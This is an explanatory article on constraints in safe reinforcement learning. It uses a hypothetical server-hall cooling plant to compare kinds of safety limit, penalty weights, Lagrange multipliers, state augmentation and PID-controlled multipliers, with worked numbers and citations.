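# Safety constraints in policy optimisation for live systems: why they are added, how they are enforced and what they guarantee

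## What does it mean to constrain a learned policy?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error how to act. At each step the program receives a description of the situation (the state), picks an action, and gets back a number (the reward) that scores the result. The policy is the rule that maps what the program observes to what it does. Training adjusts the policy, often over millions of steps, to make the total reward as large as possible. Most of the early successes came in games and simulators, where a bad action does no damage. On a machine in service it can break something, so engineers who hand such a machine to a learned policy often set a limit alongside the reward, for instance on temperature, force or voltage. Safe reinforcement learning is the study of how to specify such limits and keep a policy within them.

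A plant that cools a hall full of servers can serve as an example. Engineers have tried learned policies on real cooling plants, but this one is hypothetical and all its numbers are invented. Once a minute, the control program reads the state, which consists of the temperatures in the hall, the weather outside and the load on the servers. The action is a setting for the chillers, pumps and fans. The reward is minus the electricity used in that minute, so using less electricity gives a higher reward. The reward does not depend on temperature, so a policy trained on it alone would end up switching the chillers off.

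### The constrained problem in symbols

Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, give the definitions in what is now their usual form. Write $s_t$ for the state at step $t$, $a_t$ for the action and $r_t$ for the reward. A policy $\pi$ gives, for each state, the probability of each action. Its return is

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t\right]$$

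The $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over everything random, including weather, server load and any random choices the policy makes. The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and shrinks later rewards. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward a hundred steps ahead counts a little over a third as much as one now.

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds a second signal, the auxiliary cost $c_t$, which the program receives at each step next to the reward. The cost has its own expected total, $J_C(\pi)$, which has the same form as the return with $c_t$ in place of $r_t$, and a limit $d$ that the designer picks. The problem becomes

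$$\max_\pi \; J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d$$

Policies that satisfy the inequality are feasible, and the best policy is the feasible one with the highest return. There can be several costs, each with its own limit. Linear programming solves the problem when it is small and there is an exact model of how the system responds to each action.

For the plant, $c_t$ is 1 for each minute the hall is above its safe temperature and 0 otherwise. A run is one day, and the limit $d$ is 4. This choice is attractive because $d$ is in minutes per day, which an operator can check against the temperature log.

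Discounting spoils that. Suppose the day starts at midnight, $\gamma$ is 0.99 per minute, and the hall overheats for 400 minutes from noon onwards. The discounted total is about 0.07, well under 4, so it makes sense for the plant to add up the minutes without discounting. The mismatch also occurs in practice. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, note that the implementations they test train on discounted costs, while the evaluation counts undiscounted totals. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026) constrains the undiscounted total and uses the discounted one only to aid learning.

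### What an average permits

Even undiscounted, $J_C$ is an average over runs, so a policy can be feasible and still let the hall overheat for hours on a single day. If the hall stays cool on 99 days out of 100 and overheats for 400 minutes on the other, the average is 4 minutes a day, which is within the limit.

Even an optimal policy may meet an average limit by offsetting bad days with good ones. Much of the theory goes back to a 1999 book by Eitan Altman. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) summarises one of the book's results, that the best policy for a finite CMDP may have to choose partly at random. Suppose the plant has a thrifty setting that produces 10 hot minutes a day and an expensive setting that produces none. The thrifty setting breaks the limit of 4, and the expensive one leaves the whole allowance unused.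 Choosing at random each morning, with a 40% chance of the thrifty setting, gives a lower electricity bill than always using the expensive one. It also meets the limit with an average of exactly 4, because the days with no hot minutes offset the days with 10.

Now suppose that the chillers draw a large burst of power whenever they restart. One long stop then saves more electricity per hot minute than many short stops, so it is best to keep the allowance for a rare, very long stop. *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (Moghimi and Ávila Pires, 2026) objects to CMDPs because the optimum may combine rare catastrophes with excessive caution the rest of the time.

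A limit on the average still restricts how often very hot days can occur. Hot minutes cannot be negative, so with a mean of 4 a day, at most one day in a hundred can reach 400 (this is Markov's inequality, and the example exactly meets the bound). An average limit may be about right if heat wears the servers out slowly, but not if they shut down after ten minutes of it.

### Four kinds of limit

*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) lists seven common ways to write a safety constraint. Four of the differences between them matter most here. In what follows, $C$ is the day's total of hot minutes and $\delta$ is a small tolerated probability.

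| The limit applies to | In symbols | 99 clean days, one of 400 minutes | 4 hot minutes every day |
|---|---|---|---|
| the average accumulated cost | $\mathbb{E}[C] \le 4$ | within the limit | within the limit |
| the probability of exceeding a threshold | $P(C > 4) \le \delta$ | within it only if $\delta$ is 1% or more | within the limit |
| every run | $P(C \le 4) = 1$ | over | within the limit |
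| every step | $P(c_t = 0) = 1$ for each minute $t$ | over | over |

A limit on probability ignores the size of the excess, so five hot minutes count the same as 400. A common variant drops the total and limits only the probability that the system ever leaves a set of safe states. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers the requirement that a whole run stay inside such a set with probability at least $1-\delta$. Wachi and colleagues call constraints of this type quite challenging to solve directly, and most methods approximate them. The probability of at least one hot minute in a day is never larger than the expected number of hot minutes, so one approximation keeps that probability below 1% by holding the expected number below 0.01. This is safe but can be stricter than necessary, because hot minutes tend to come in clumps. A plant that overheats for 400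 minutes on one day in a thousand has a 0.1% probability of overheating on a given day, well inside the target, but its expected number of hot minutes is 0.4, forty times the limit.

A limit on every run also requires the policy to know how much of the allowance has been used. Whether the plant can run hot for another minute at five in the afternoon without exceeding its limit depends on how many hot minutes it has had since midnight, which the current temperatures and loads do not show. Sauté RL, a method from 2022, therefore adds the remaining fraction of the allowance to the state. For the plant, this fraction would start each day at 1 and fall by a quarter with every hot minute. The policy needs no such counter under the plain average limit.

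Per-step constraints suit equipment that can be ruined by exceeding a limit once. Kushwaha and colleagues give motor torque, grid voltage and the pressure in a chemical reactor as examples. These constraints are the hardest to satisfy, because staying within the limit at other steps can't make up for a single violation. A weaker constraint, written in almost the same way, requires only that the *expected* cost at each step stay under a threshold. A plant with a 1% chance of overheating at noon every day could satisfy it indefinitely.

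### Which of these is "hard"?

Authors call nearly all of these constraints "hard". Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Learning in Robotics*, reserve the word for constraints that hold at every step with certainty. They rank constraints that hold with a stated probability below these, and put constraints that a method only encourages at the bottom, along with the CMDP's limit on expected cost. *A Near-Optimal Algorithm for Safe Reinforcement Learning Under Instantaneous Hard Constraints* (2023) also uses "hard" for a limit at each step, but in *Enforcing Hard Constraints with Soft Barriers* (2022) the hard constraint is a bound on the probability of reaching an unsafe region. Kushwaha and colleagues use the word for per-step limits in one passage and for the CMDP's cost limits in another.

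*A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls a constraint hard if its limit equals the lowest cost that any run can have, usually zero, and soft if the limit is any looser. By this definition, the plant's limit of 4 is soft, and a limit of 0 on the same average would be hard. Since hot minutes cannot be negative, an average of zero requires every day and every minute to be zero (leaving aside events of probability zero), so the four kinds of limit become equivalent.

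"Soft" can also describe a way of counting violations. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Instantaneous Constraints* (2023) contrasts hard violation with a "soft" count, which adds up all the steps before checking for an excess, so steps under the limit can offset steps over it. If the hall is two degrees above its temperature limit for one hour and two degrees below it for the next, the soft count is zero.

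From here on, a hard constraint means a requirement that the problem statement does not allow a policy to violate in exchange for more reward. All four limits in the table are hard in this sense, including the limit on the average: a policy that averages 5 hot minutes is infeasible however much electricity it saves. Calling a constraint hard does not guarantee that a trained policy will meet it. This usage differs from that of *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), which classes most of the field's work under soft constraints, but it separates what a designer asks for from what an algorithm delivers. An expectation constraint limits the average accumulated cost, and a per-step constraint must hold at every moment of every run.

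### Limits on the bad days

Several recent papers keep the CMDP's structure but replace the average with a measure more sensitive to bad runs. A popular choice is the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average over the worst fraction of runs. For the plant with one terrible day in a hundred, the worst tenth consists of that day and nine clean ones, so its CVaR is 40 minutes, ten times the limit. A CVaR limit of 4 minutes would rule this policy out, but it would still allow one day of 40 minutes in every hundred, so it doesn't keep every run under 4 minutes.

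Tetteh and Fleming measured the worst tenth of episodes for five standard algorithms on three simulated navigation tasks, where the limit was a total cost of 25 per episode. On one task, CPO, which Achiam and colleagues proposed, had an average cost of 19, but its worst tenth of episodes averaged 139. None of the nine combinations of algorithm and task that they report kept the worst tenth within 25. The title of their paper slightly overstates this result, because eight of the nine also exceeded the limit on average, so only the CPO result clearly shows a policy that is safe on average but unsafe in the tail.

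Moghimi and Ávila Pires instead constrain the expected *excess*, the part of each run's cost above the limit. Days below the limit then count as zero, so they can't offset the plant's 400-minute day, which has an excess of 396 minutes, though enough of them will still lower the average. In a simulated driving task, a version of their method with an ordinary average limit averaged just under the limit but often exceeded it in single episodes, sometimes reaching more than twice the limit. The version that limited the excess brought the expected excess close to zero and gave up relatively little return. Their policy also takes the limit as an input, so an operator could tighten it from 4 minutes to 2 without retraining the policy.

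Other proposals also change how cost is measured. *SteinGate* (2026) applies a smooth function to each run's total cost before averaging, and the choice of function determines which part of the distribution gets the most weight. Lee, Pougkakiotis and Saglam (2025), in *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, use a broader family of risk measures and show how to wrap it around standard learning algorithms.

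### Safety while learning and safety in service

All the limits above apply to one fixed policy, but trial and error first produces a long series of unfinished policies, each of which acts on the live system. If the plant's final policy never overheats the hall but took 100 days to learn, at 40 hot minutes a day, the servers have still been through 4,000 hot minutes.

In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019) therefore recommend reporting the cost rate, which is the average cost over all of training, as well as the return and cost of the final policy. For the plant, the cost rate would be 40 minutes a day and the final policy's cost would be zero.

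The surveyed algorithms differ widely in whether and when they guarantee safety. Wachi and colleagues list 18 that learn by interaction under an expectation constraint. Five have a safety guarantee only after learning has converged, and one also has a guarantee during training. The survey lists no guarantee for the other twelve. By contrast, seven of the eight algorithms listed for per-step constraints with a fixed threshold have guarantees both during training and after convergence. Much of the work on these per-step constraints began with the problem of exploring safely, in applications such as planetary rovers and medical treatment.

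These guarantees require some prior knowledge. If nobody knows at which fan speed the hall overheats, a program that starts with no knowledge can find out only by overheating it. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Instantaneous Constraints* accepts that violations are unavoidable for an agent that learns an environment from scratch. More generally, Brunke and colleagues note that a safety guarantee can come only from the assumptions and structure in the formal problem. For the plant, the prior knowledge might be a rough model of how fast the hall warms up, or a setting that operators already know to be safe.

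Safety during training matters most when a policy learns on the live system, where every exploratory action has real consequences. Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning*, point out that real systems have no separate environment for training, that there is often only one copy of the system, and that a step can take hours in some industrial settings. However, a program that explores cautiously gathers data about only a small part of what the system can do.

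A good simulator removes the danger, but *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (2019) found that one was rarely available for the systems it considered. A simulator may omit the heat that lingers behind a badly placed rack, for example, so a policy that satisfies its constraints in simulation can violate them in the data hall.

The third option is to learn from the existing controller's logs. Wachi and colleagues describe such offline methods as inherently safe during training, since the program never touches the system. That is true, but it doesn't guarantee that the program will be safe from its first day in service. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues warn that logs may hold far less data, and cover far fewer situations, than learning algorithms are designed for. If operators have always kept the hall five degrees below its temperature limit, the logs have no data on what happens near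 that limit, and a prediction of 4 hot minutes a day is an extrapolation.

Engineers can enforce constraints differently during training and deployment. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) suggests penalising violations during training, where they do no harm if they occur in simulation, and strictly checking each action once the policy is in service. The strict check needs an accurate model of the system, which engineers often lack when they turn to learning.

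## Why not put safety into the reward?

A penalty for violations doesn't need a constraint behind it. The designer can subtract a fixed amount from the reward for each unit of cost and leave the rest to an ordinary learning algorithm, which then maximises the return on

$$r_t - \lambda c_t$$

The designer picks $\lambda$ before training and keeps it fixed. If reward and cost use the same discounting, a policy's score is $J(\pi) - \lambda J_C(\pi)$, its return minus $\lambda$ times its expected cost. The limit $d$ no longer appears in the problem. For the cooling plant, $\lambda$ is the amount of electricity worth using to avoid one hot minute.

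Adding a safety penalty to the reward is easy and often good enough. *Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) opposes fixed penalties for strict requirements anywhere in deep learning, but grants that a penalty leaves a single objective that standard training software can handle, adds almost no computation and often gives acceptable results. In reinforcement learning, the designer can use any algorithm that maximises a reward. Engineers have used such penalties on real equipment, including a data-centre cooling system.

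Ramirez and colleagues also accept that a penalty can describe the problem better than a limit does. Suppose heat does nothing except wear the servers out, each hot minute costs 20 euros in wear, and electricity costs 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. Then $\lambda$ should be 200 kilowatt-hours per hot minute, and the penalised reward is the plant's running cost with a minus sign. A limit of 4 would be a mistake here, because it would allow 4 hot minutes a day for trivial savings and rule out a fifth however much money it saved.

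### Finding the price

Most operators can't say how large the penalty for a hot minute should be. They are more likely to have a limit on hot minutes, from a contract or a manufacturer's specification. The $\lambda$ that leads to 4 hot minutes a day depends on how much electricity a policy can save by letting the hall overheat, and nobody knows that before training. So the designer guesses a value, trains a policy, measures the result and tries again.

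Achiam and colleagues tested how much the choice of a fixed penalty matters. In their Ant-Circle task, a simulated four-legged robot earns reward for running in a wide circle but has to stay inside a safe zone narrower than the circle. They trained it with fixed penalties of 1, 5 and 50. With a penalty of 1, the robot earned plenty of reward but violated the constraint heavily. With 5, it kept violations low but never learned to earn any reward. Their own algorithm, CPO, recalculates the penalty at every update, and it kept violations near the allowed limit. They tried only three fixed values, and one between 1 and 5 might have worked, but a designer would have had to find it without knowing in advance where it was.

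Suitable penalty weights get harder to find with each added requirement. Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021), in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated character to reach a goal while keeping a marker in view 90% of the time, staying off lava 99% of the time and avoiding running out of energy 99% of the time. They tried seven penalty weights for each requirement, from 0.1 to 10 times the scale of the main reward. With only the marker requirement, all seven runs met it and many also did well at the task. With the marker and lava requirements, 2 of 49 runs produced a good policy that met both. With all three requirements, none of the 343 runs did.

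A more efficient search than a grid would find the right coefficient in fewer runs. Ramirez and colleagues describe one that repeatedly halves the search range, for a neural network that needed at least half of its weights to be zero. It took seven complete training runs to get within a percentage point of the target, while a constrained method needed one. On a live plant, every run with too low a coefficient would also overheat real servers.

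The right penalty can also change during training. Achiam and colleagues saw this with a rival method that adapts its penalty multiplier as it learns. On Ant-Circle, the robot roughly respected its limit until it learned to run, at around iteration 350. Running made violations much more rewarding, so the correct multiplier jumped, and the adaptive one could not catch up in time. A fixed penalty suited to the robot before it could run would have been too low from then on.

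*Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) provides more recent evidence, from networks that improve over successive episodes without any change to their weights. The paper tests eight fixed penalty multipliers between 0.3 and 1000, and its selection rule requires the return to stay close to its unpenalised level. On one task, CarGoal, no multiplier met this requirement, so the paper used the smallest, 0.3. When the multiplier was allowed to adapt, it peaked within the first three episodes on the navigation and velocity tasks and then slowly declined. This is weaker evidence than the ant example that the right multiplier changes over time, since the update rule itself also moves the multiplier.

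Limits can be hard to choose too. Roy and colleagues mention earlier experiments in which researchers had to train without constraints to find the typical range of costs before they could set sensible thresholds. They propose using only costs that are 1 when some behaviour occurs and 0 when it doesn't. The limit is then a frequency, such as "on lava at most 1% of the time", which a designer can write down without knowing the scale of the reward. The plant's hot minutes already have this form.

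### When no price works

The difficulty so far has been finding $\lambda$, but in some problems no suitable $\lambda$ exists. The plant's two settings, the expensive one (A) and the thrifty one (B), can serve as an example. Compared with the old controller, A saves 8% of the electricity with no hot minutes, and B saves 14% with 10 hot minutes a day. Under the average limit of 4 hot minutes a day, the best plan is again to use B on 40% of days and A on the rest, which saves $0.6 \times 8 + 0.4 \times 14 = 10.4$%.

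If we replace the limit with a penalty of $\lambda$ percentage points of savings per hot minute, A scores 8, B scores $14 - 10\lambda$, and the mixture scores $10.4 - 4\lambda$.

| $\lambda$ | A every day | B on 40% of days | B every day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 8.0 | 9.2 | 11.0 |
| 0.6 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| 0.9 | 8.0 | 6.8 | 5.0 |

B scores highest for any $\lambda$ below 0.6 but breaks the limit, while A scores highest for any $\lambda$ above 0.6 but leaves 2.4 points of savings unused. The mixture can never beat both because its score is a weighted average of theirs. At exactly 0.6, all the plans tie, including using B every day. If the operator relaxed the limit from 4 to 6, the best plan would be to use B on 60% of days, for a saving of 11.6%, but the tie would still occur at 0.6.

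A third setting can make the penalty work. Suppose C saves 12% with 4 hot minutes every day. It beats the mixture, and any $\lambda$ between a third and 1 selects it, so a rough guess would be enough. But if C saves only 10%, no $\lambda$ selects it, because C beats B only when $\lambda$ is above two thirds and beats A only when $\lambda$ is below a half. In general, a fixed penalty can single out a policy only if no mixture of other policies does at least as well on both reward and cost.

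If an operator won't let the plant choose its setting at random each morning, that second version of C is the best setting within the limit, but the penalty misses it. In the essay *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, the reinforcement-learning theorist Szepesvári (2020) notes that engineers are hard to persuade to use randomised policies because the decisions are difficult to explain and reproduce. Ruling out these policies makes the problem harder to compute, though. Even checking whether any non-random policy meets the limits is NP-hard, which means that no known method does it efficiently in every case.

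Ramirez and colleagues found a similar jump between extremes when they trained a classifier whose average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70%. They tried 20 penalty coefficients spread over six orders of magnitude. The 14 smallest left the average at 54% or below, and the six largest pushed it to 75% or more. With an adaptive multiplier, 15 of 20 step sizes hit the target. Accuracy at the target was 84%, compared with 74% for the penalty that came closest. Unlike the plant, this task may well have a coefficient that works, and Ramirez and colleagues say a finer sweep could find one. They argue that the coefficient has to be nearly exact, while a wide range of step sizes works. They also give a purely mathematical example in which every coefficient leads to one extreme or the other. The plain adaptive method also fails on that example and needs damping to converge.

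They also have an objection that concerns people more than algorithms. An engineer who lowers $\lambda$ from 0.7 to 0.5 takes the plant from no hot minutes a day to 10, and the change can look like routine tuning. Raising $d$ from 4 to 10 also permits 10 hot minutes a day, but anyone who reads the specification can see that the requirement has changed. A penalised plant's hot minutes still appear in its temperature log, but there is no stated limit to compare them with.

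### Can a reward express a limit?

This question is part of an older dispute over Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, which holds that maximising the expected total of a single number, the reward, can capture everything we mean by goals and purposes. If the hypothesis is right, a safety limit is just a clumsy way to express something that could be written into the reward.

Szepesvári thinks CMDPs count against the hypothesis. An ordinary decision problem with one reward and finitely many states and actions always has an optimal policy that doesn't randomise, but in some constrained problems every optimal policy randomises. He calls it the scalarization fallacy to think that the optimal multiplier, 0.6 for the plant, merges reward and cost into the one correct reward. The constrained optimum does maximise the merged reward, but so do some policies that break the limit.

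He compares this to rock-paper-scissors. If Bob picks each move a third of the time, Alice's expected winnings are zero whatever she plays, so always playing rock looks as good as any other strategy. But Bob can exploit it by changing his own strategy, which he couldn't do if Alice also picked at random. In the plant, the multiplier corresponds to Bob. Choosing B every day is a best response only while the multiplier stays at 0.6, and a multiplier that responded to the 10 hot minutes would rise. Little randomness is needed, because with $n$ limits, some optimal policy randomises in at most $n$ states.

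Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is enough for convex MDPs*, reach the same negative result for a wider class of problems that includes CMDPs. They show that no stationary reward, meaning a fixed function of the current state and action, can express these problems. The reward that is "enough" in their title changes during learning, because a second player sets it in a game against the policy. Bowling, Martin and colleagues, in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, set out to specify which requirements on goals make the hypothesis true.

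Whether a suitable reward always exists may not matter much to a designer. Roy and colleagues point out that even if one does, it may be too complicated for anyone to write down.

The negative results are also narrower than a general claim that constraints can express more than rewards. Szepesvári's theorem rules out an ordinary decision problem with the *same* states and actions, but leaves open what a reward can express when the state contains more information.

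### Adding the remaining allowance to the state

Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) use that opening in *Sauté RL*. As described earlier, their method adds the unspent part of the cost allowance to the state. The program receives its normal reward while some allowance remains, and a large fixed penalty at every step once the run has overspent. Because the modified problem has no separate constraint, any standard algorithm will run on it. They prove that if the penalty is infinite, an optimal policy for the modified problem is also optimal among policies that stay within the limit on every run, provided it avoids the penalty altogether.

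The counter makes a big difference in the A/B example. Suppose B overheats the hall for one minute at midnight and again every 144 minutes. Suppose also that both settings save electricity at a steady rate, and that the policy may switch from B to A once during the day. A policy given the counter can run B until just before the fifth hot minute, 40% of the way through the day, and then switch to A. It saves 10.4% with 4 hot minutes every day, without a coin toss.

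A fixed penalty can now select this plan. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (Jiang, Mai and colleagues, 2023) proposes a version that subtracts $\lambda$ for every unit of cost in a run that ends over the limit, and nothing in a run that stays within it. The switching plan then scores 10.4 and B all day scores $14 - 10\lambda$, so the switching plan is the best choice for any $\lambda$ above 0.36. The value of $\lambda$ no longer needs to be exact, because runs within the limit aren't penalised.

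In Sootla and colleagues' experiments, the size of the penalty still mattered somewhat. On a simulated double pendulum, they normally set it to 200. Raising it from 0 to 100 reduced the number of runs over the limit, but at 10,000 and above some runs exceeded it again. They attribute this to numerical problems, because the ordinary cost of a step lies between 0 and 1. On a simpler pendulum task, three standard algorithms with the counter added kept all their test runs within the limit, while CPO and the adaptive-multiplier methods did not. On a harder navigation task, a few runs still went over. Without the counter, the double-pendulum policy became too cautious and left part of its allowance unused. The method doesn't prevent violations during training.

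These results answer Szepesvári only in part, because he considered a limit on the average over runs, whereas Sauté RL enforces a limit on every run. The two limits happen to permit the same saving in the example above, but they would not if the chillers used a burst of power to restart. An average limit would then favour rare, very long stops, which a daily counter rules out. Many operators would be glad to lose that option. Those who want it could let the counter run for a month, with a limit of 120 hot minutes, but this would still be a limit on every run, with each run now lasting a month. A true average is taken over many runs, and the argument about mixtures of settings also applies to mixtures of whole runs. A fixed reward scores a mixture of runs at the average of their scores, however much of each run's history the policy can use.

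Jiang and colleagues also try to cover the other kinds of limit. They prove that a large enough finite $\lambda$ keeps the average cost within its limit, though it need not give the best such policy. The size required depends on how far the runs within the limit stay below it on average. If some policy uses exactly the full allowance on every run, as the switching plan does, that gap is zero and the theorem gives no finite value. Their formula does give a finite value for a limit on the probability of going over. To keep that probability under 1% in the plant, the formula gives a $\lambda$ of at least 90, although 0.36 is enough.

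Jiang and colleagues also prove that slightly different penalties exactly match a limit on the probability or on the expected excess. But the level of the limit depends on $\lambda$, and the designer doesn't know it beforehand. An operator who wants at most one bad day in a hundred still has to search for the $\lambda$ that gives that limit. In their own implementation for the average limit, they start with an initial $\lambda$ and cut it by 5%, down to a set minimum, whenever the worst of the recent training runs stayed within the limit, so the penalty is no longer fixed.

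## How does a learned penalty weight enforce a constraint?

A program can learn $\lambda$ during training, so nobody has to guess it beforehand. It trains the policy on reward minus $\lambda$ times cost, measures how much cost the policy incurs, and raises $\lambda$ if the cost is above its limit or lowers $\lambda$ if it is below. A weight adjusted in this way is called a Lagrange multiplier. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) describes the method as perhaps the most commonly used in constrained reinforcement learning.

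### From the limit to the multiplier

The Lagrangian combines the return, the cost and the limit in one expression:

$$L(\pi, \lambda) = J(\pi) - \lambda\,\bigl(J_C(\pi) - d\bigr), \qquad \lambda \ge 0$$

The constrained problem can be treated as a game in which one player picks the policy to maximise $L$, and an opponent then picks $\lambda$ to minimise it. If the policy breaks the limit, the bracket is positive, and the opponent can lower $L$ without bound by raising $\lambda$. If the policy keeps to the limit, the opponent can do no better than $\lambda = 0$, which leaves $L$ equal to the return. The first player should therefore choose the policy with the highest return among those that keep to the limit, which solves the original constrained problem.

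Learning algorithms reverse the order and fix $\lambda$ before they look for a policy. The term $\lambda d$ is then a constant, so the best policy maximises $J - \lambda J_C$, just as with a fixed penalty. For the cooling plant with a limit of 4 hot minutes a day, $L$ is $8 + 4\lambda$ under setting A (8% saved, no hot minutes) and $14 - 6\lambda$ under setting B (14% saved, 10 hot minutes a day). The larger of these two values is smallest at $\lambda = 0.6$, where both equal 10.4. The best mixture of A and B that meets the limit also saves 10.4%. Without mixing, choosing the policy first would give 8, while choosing $\lambda$ first would give 10.4.

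The 0.6 is the price of the limit: each extra hot minute allowed per day adds 0.6 points to the best saving.

A program that doesn't know the savings in advance can find this price by moving $\lambda$ downhill on $L$. The slope of $L$ with respect to $\lambda$ is $d - J_C$, so the update is

$$\lambda_{k+1} = \max\bigl(0,\; \lambda_k + \eta\,(J_C(\pi_k) - d)\bigr)$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size. The multiplier $\lambda$ rises when the measured cost exceeds the limit and falls when the cost is below it. It can't go below zero, because a negative $\lambda$ would add reward for hot minutes.

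### The loop by hand

Suppose $\lambda$ starts at 0 and $\eta$ is 0.05. At each update, the program finds the best policy for the current $\lambda$, runs it long enough to measure its hot minutes, and then changes $\lambda$. B is 6 minutes over the limit, so $\lambda$ rises by 0.3 whenever the plant uses it. A is 4 minutes under, so $\lambda$ falls by 0.2. The settings tie when $\lambda$ is 0.6, and in the table the program breaks the tie by picking B.

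| Update | $\lambda$ | Best policy | Hot minutes a day | Change in $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | B | 10 | +0.3 |
| 2 | 0.3 | B | 10 | +0.3 |
| 3 | 0.6 | B | 10 | +0.3 |
| 4 | 0.9 | A | 0 | −0.2 |
| 5 | 0.7 | A | 0 | −0.2 |
| 6 | 0.5 | B | 10 | +0.3 |
| 7 | 0.8 | A | 0 | −0.2 |
| 8 | 0.6 | B | 10 | +0.3 |

The first three policies break the limit. The eighth update brings $\lambda$ back to 0.9, and from there the sequence A, A, B, A, B repeats forever.

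The average over the repeating sequence is exactly 4 hot minutes. Each update changes $\lambda$ by $\eta$ times the excess over the limit, so if $\lambda$ returns to an earlier value without touching zero, the excesses in between add up to zero. More generally, if $\lambda$ starts at 0, the average excess over the first $K$ policies is at most $\lambda_K / (\eta K)$, which shrinks towards zero as $K$ grows, as long as $\lambda$ stays bounded.

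But no policy in the sequence averages 4 minutes. Two in five average 10 minutes, and an operator who stops training at the wrong moment installs one of those. A guarantee about the average over training therefore provides little assurance about the last policy.

Changing the step size doesn't fix this, because no value of $\lambda$ selects the mixture and the loop can only alternate between the settings. With $\eta = 0.01$, $\lambda$ ends up between 0.58 and 0.66, but the plant still uses B two times in five, and eleven policies break the limit at the start. With $\eta = 0.15$, only one policy breaks the limit at the start, but the plant still uses B two times in five.

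The starting value of $\lambda$ also matters. If $\lambda$ starts at 3 and $\eta$ is again 0.05, the plant uses A for twelve updates before it tries B, and so misses available savings.

### Delay and overshoot

In this loop the policy responds fully to each new $\lambda$. A neural network changes only a little at each update, so it lags behind. Suppose the plant can gradually change $p$, the share of days on which it uses B. It then saves $8 + 6p$ per cent and has $10p$ hot minutes a day. The slope of $L$ with respect to $p$ is $6 - 10\lambda$, so $p$ grows while $\lambda$ is below 0.6 and shrinks while it is above. For very small steps, with $\kappa$ as the policy's step size and $t$ counting updates,

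$$\frac{dp}{dt} = \kappa\,(6 - 10\lambda), \qquad \frac{d\lambda}{dt} = \eta\,(10p - 4), \qquad \frac{d^2p}{dt^2} = -100\,\kappa\eta\,(p - 0.4)$$

The last equation also describes a mass on a frictionless spring. As long as $p$ stays between 0 and 1 and $\lambda$ stays positive, $p$ swings around 0.4 and never settles. When $p$ falls back to 0.4, the plant meets its limit, but $\lambda$ is then at its peak, so $p$ keeps falling and the plant becomes too cautious. $\lambda$ then falls far enough for $p$ to recover, but it keeps falling until it is too low, and $p$ overshoots the limit again.

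Stooke and colleagues saw the same pattern when they trained a simulated four-legged robot. The cost and the multiplier both oscillated throughout training, a quarter of a cycle apart. A plain multiplier also caused oscillations, or overshoot that was slow to settle, in most tasks in Safety Gym, the simulated robot benchmark by Ray and colleagues. In many problems the curvature of the return and the cost damps the oscillations somewhat, so they can die out. But each time the cost swings over the limit, training produces more unsafe policies, and the convergence proofs that Stooke and colleagues cite require $\lambda$ to change more slowly than the policy, which prolongs the delay.

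PPO-Lag adds a plain multiplier to PPO, a widely used learning algorithm that keeps each policy update small. Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, tested how the multiplier's starting value affects this method. High starting values often made the policy too cautious, while low ones could lead to long violations or an oscillating cost.

### PID control of the multiplier

Control engineers have a standard treatment for such oscillations. Stooke and colleagues point out that the plain update is a form of integral control, because $\lambda$ is proportional to the accumulated excess. Many industrial controllers add a proportional and a derivative term, which makes them PID controllers, and Stooke and colleagues do the same for the multiplier. Write $\Delta_k = J_C(\pi_k) - d$ for the current excess and $I_k$ for the running sum of excesses, which may not fall below zero. Their rule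 is

$$\lambda_k = \max\Bigl(0,\; K_P\,\Delta_k + K_I\,I_k + K_D \max\bigl(0,\, J_C(\pi_k) - J_C(\pi_{k-1})\bigr)\Bigr)$$

The designer chooses the three gains $K_P$, $K_I$ and $K_D$. If $K_P$ and $K_D$ are zero, the rule reduces to the plain multiplier, with $K_I$ in place of $\eta$.

The proportional term in $\lambda$ depends on the present excess, so it falls as soon as the cost does, even if the running sum is still high. In the plant's equation, it adds the missing friction term, $-100\,\kappa K_P\,dp/dt$, to the right-hand side, and $p$ settles at 0.4. This term can't help if the plant must choose either A or B outright.

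The derivative term raises the multiplier whenever cost rises, even below the limit. If the plant goes from 1 hot minute a day to 3, it is still within its limit of 4, but the derivative term adds $2K_D$ to the multiplier. The term is zero when cost falls, so it never slows a return to safety.

The integral term removes any lasting excess. With proportional control alone and $K_P = 0.2$, the plant would settle at 7 hot minutes a day, because an excess of 3 minutes is needed to produce the necessary $\lambda$ of 0.6. The integral term is a running sum of the excess, so it can hold $\lambda$ at 0.6 when the current excess is zero.

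Stooke and colleagues set the gains by hand in their tests on Safety Gym. On one hard task, the proportional term damped the oscillations at all four cost limits they tried. A plain multiplier with a large step also stopped the oscillations, but $\lambda$ then jumped between extremes and the robot earned less reward. Adding proportional control reduced the total violation during training in all four environments they compared, over a wide range of integral gains. In another example, the derivative term removed the remaining overshoot.

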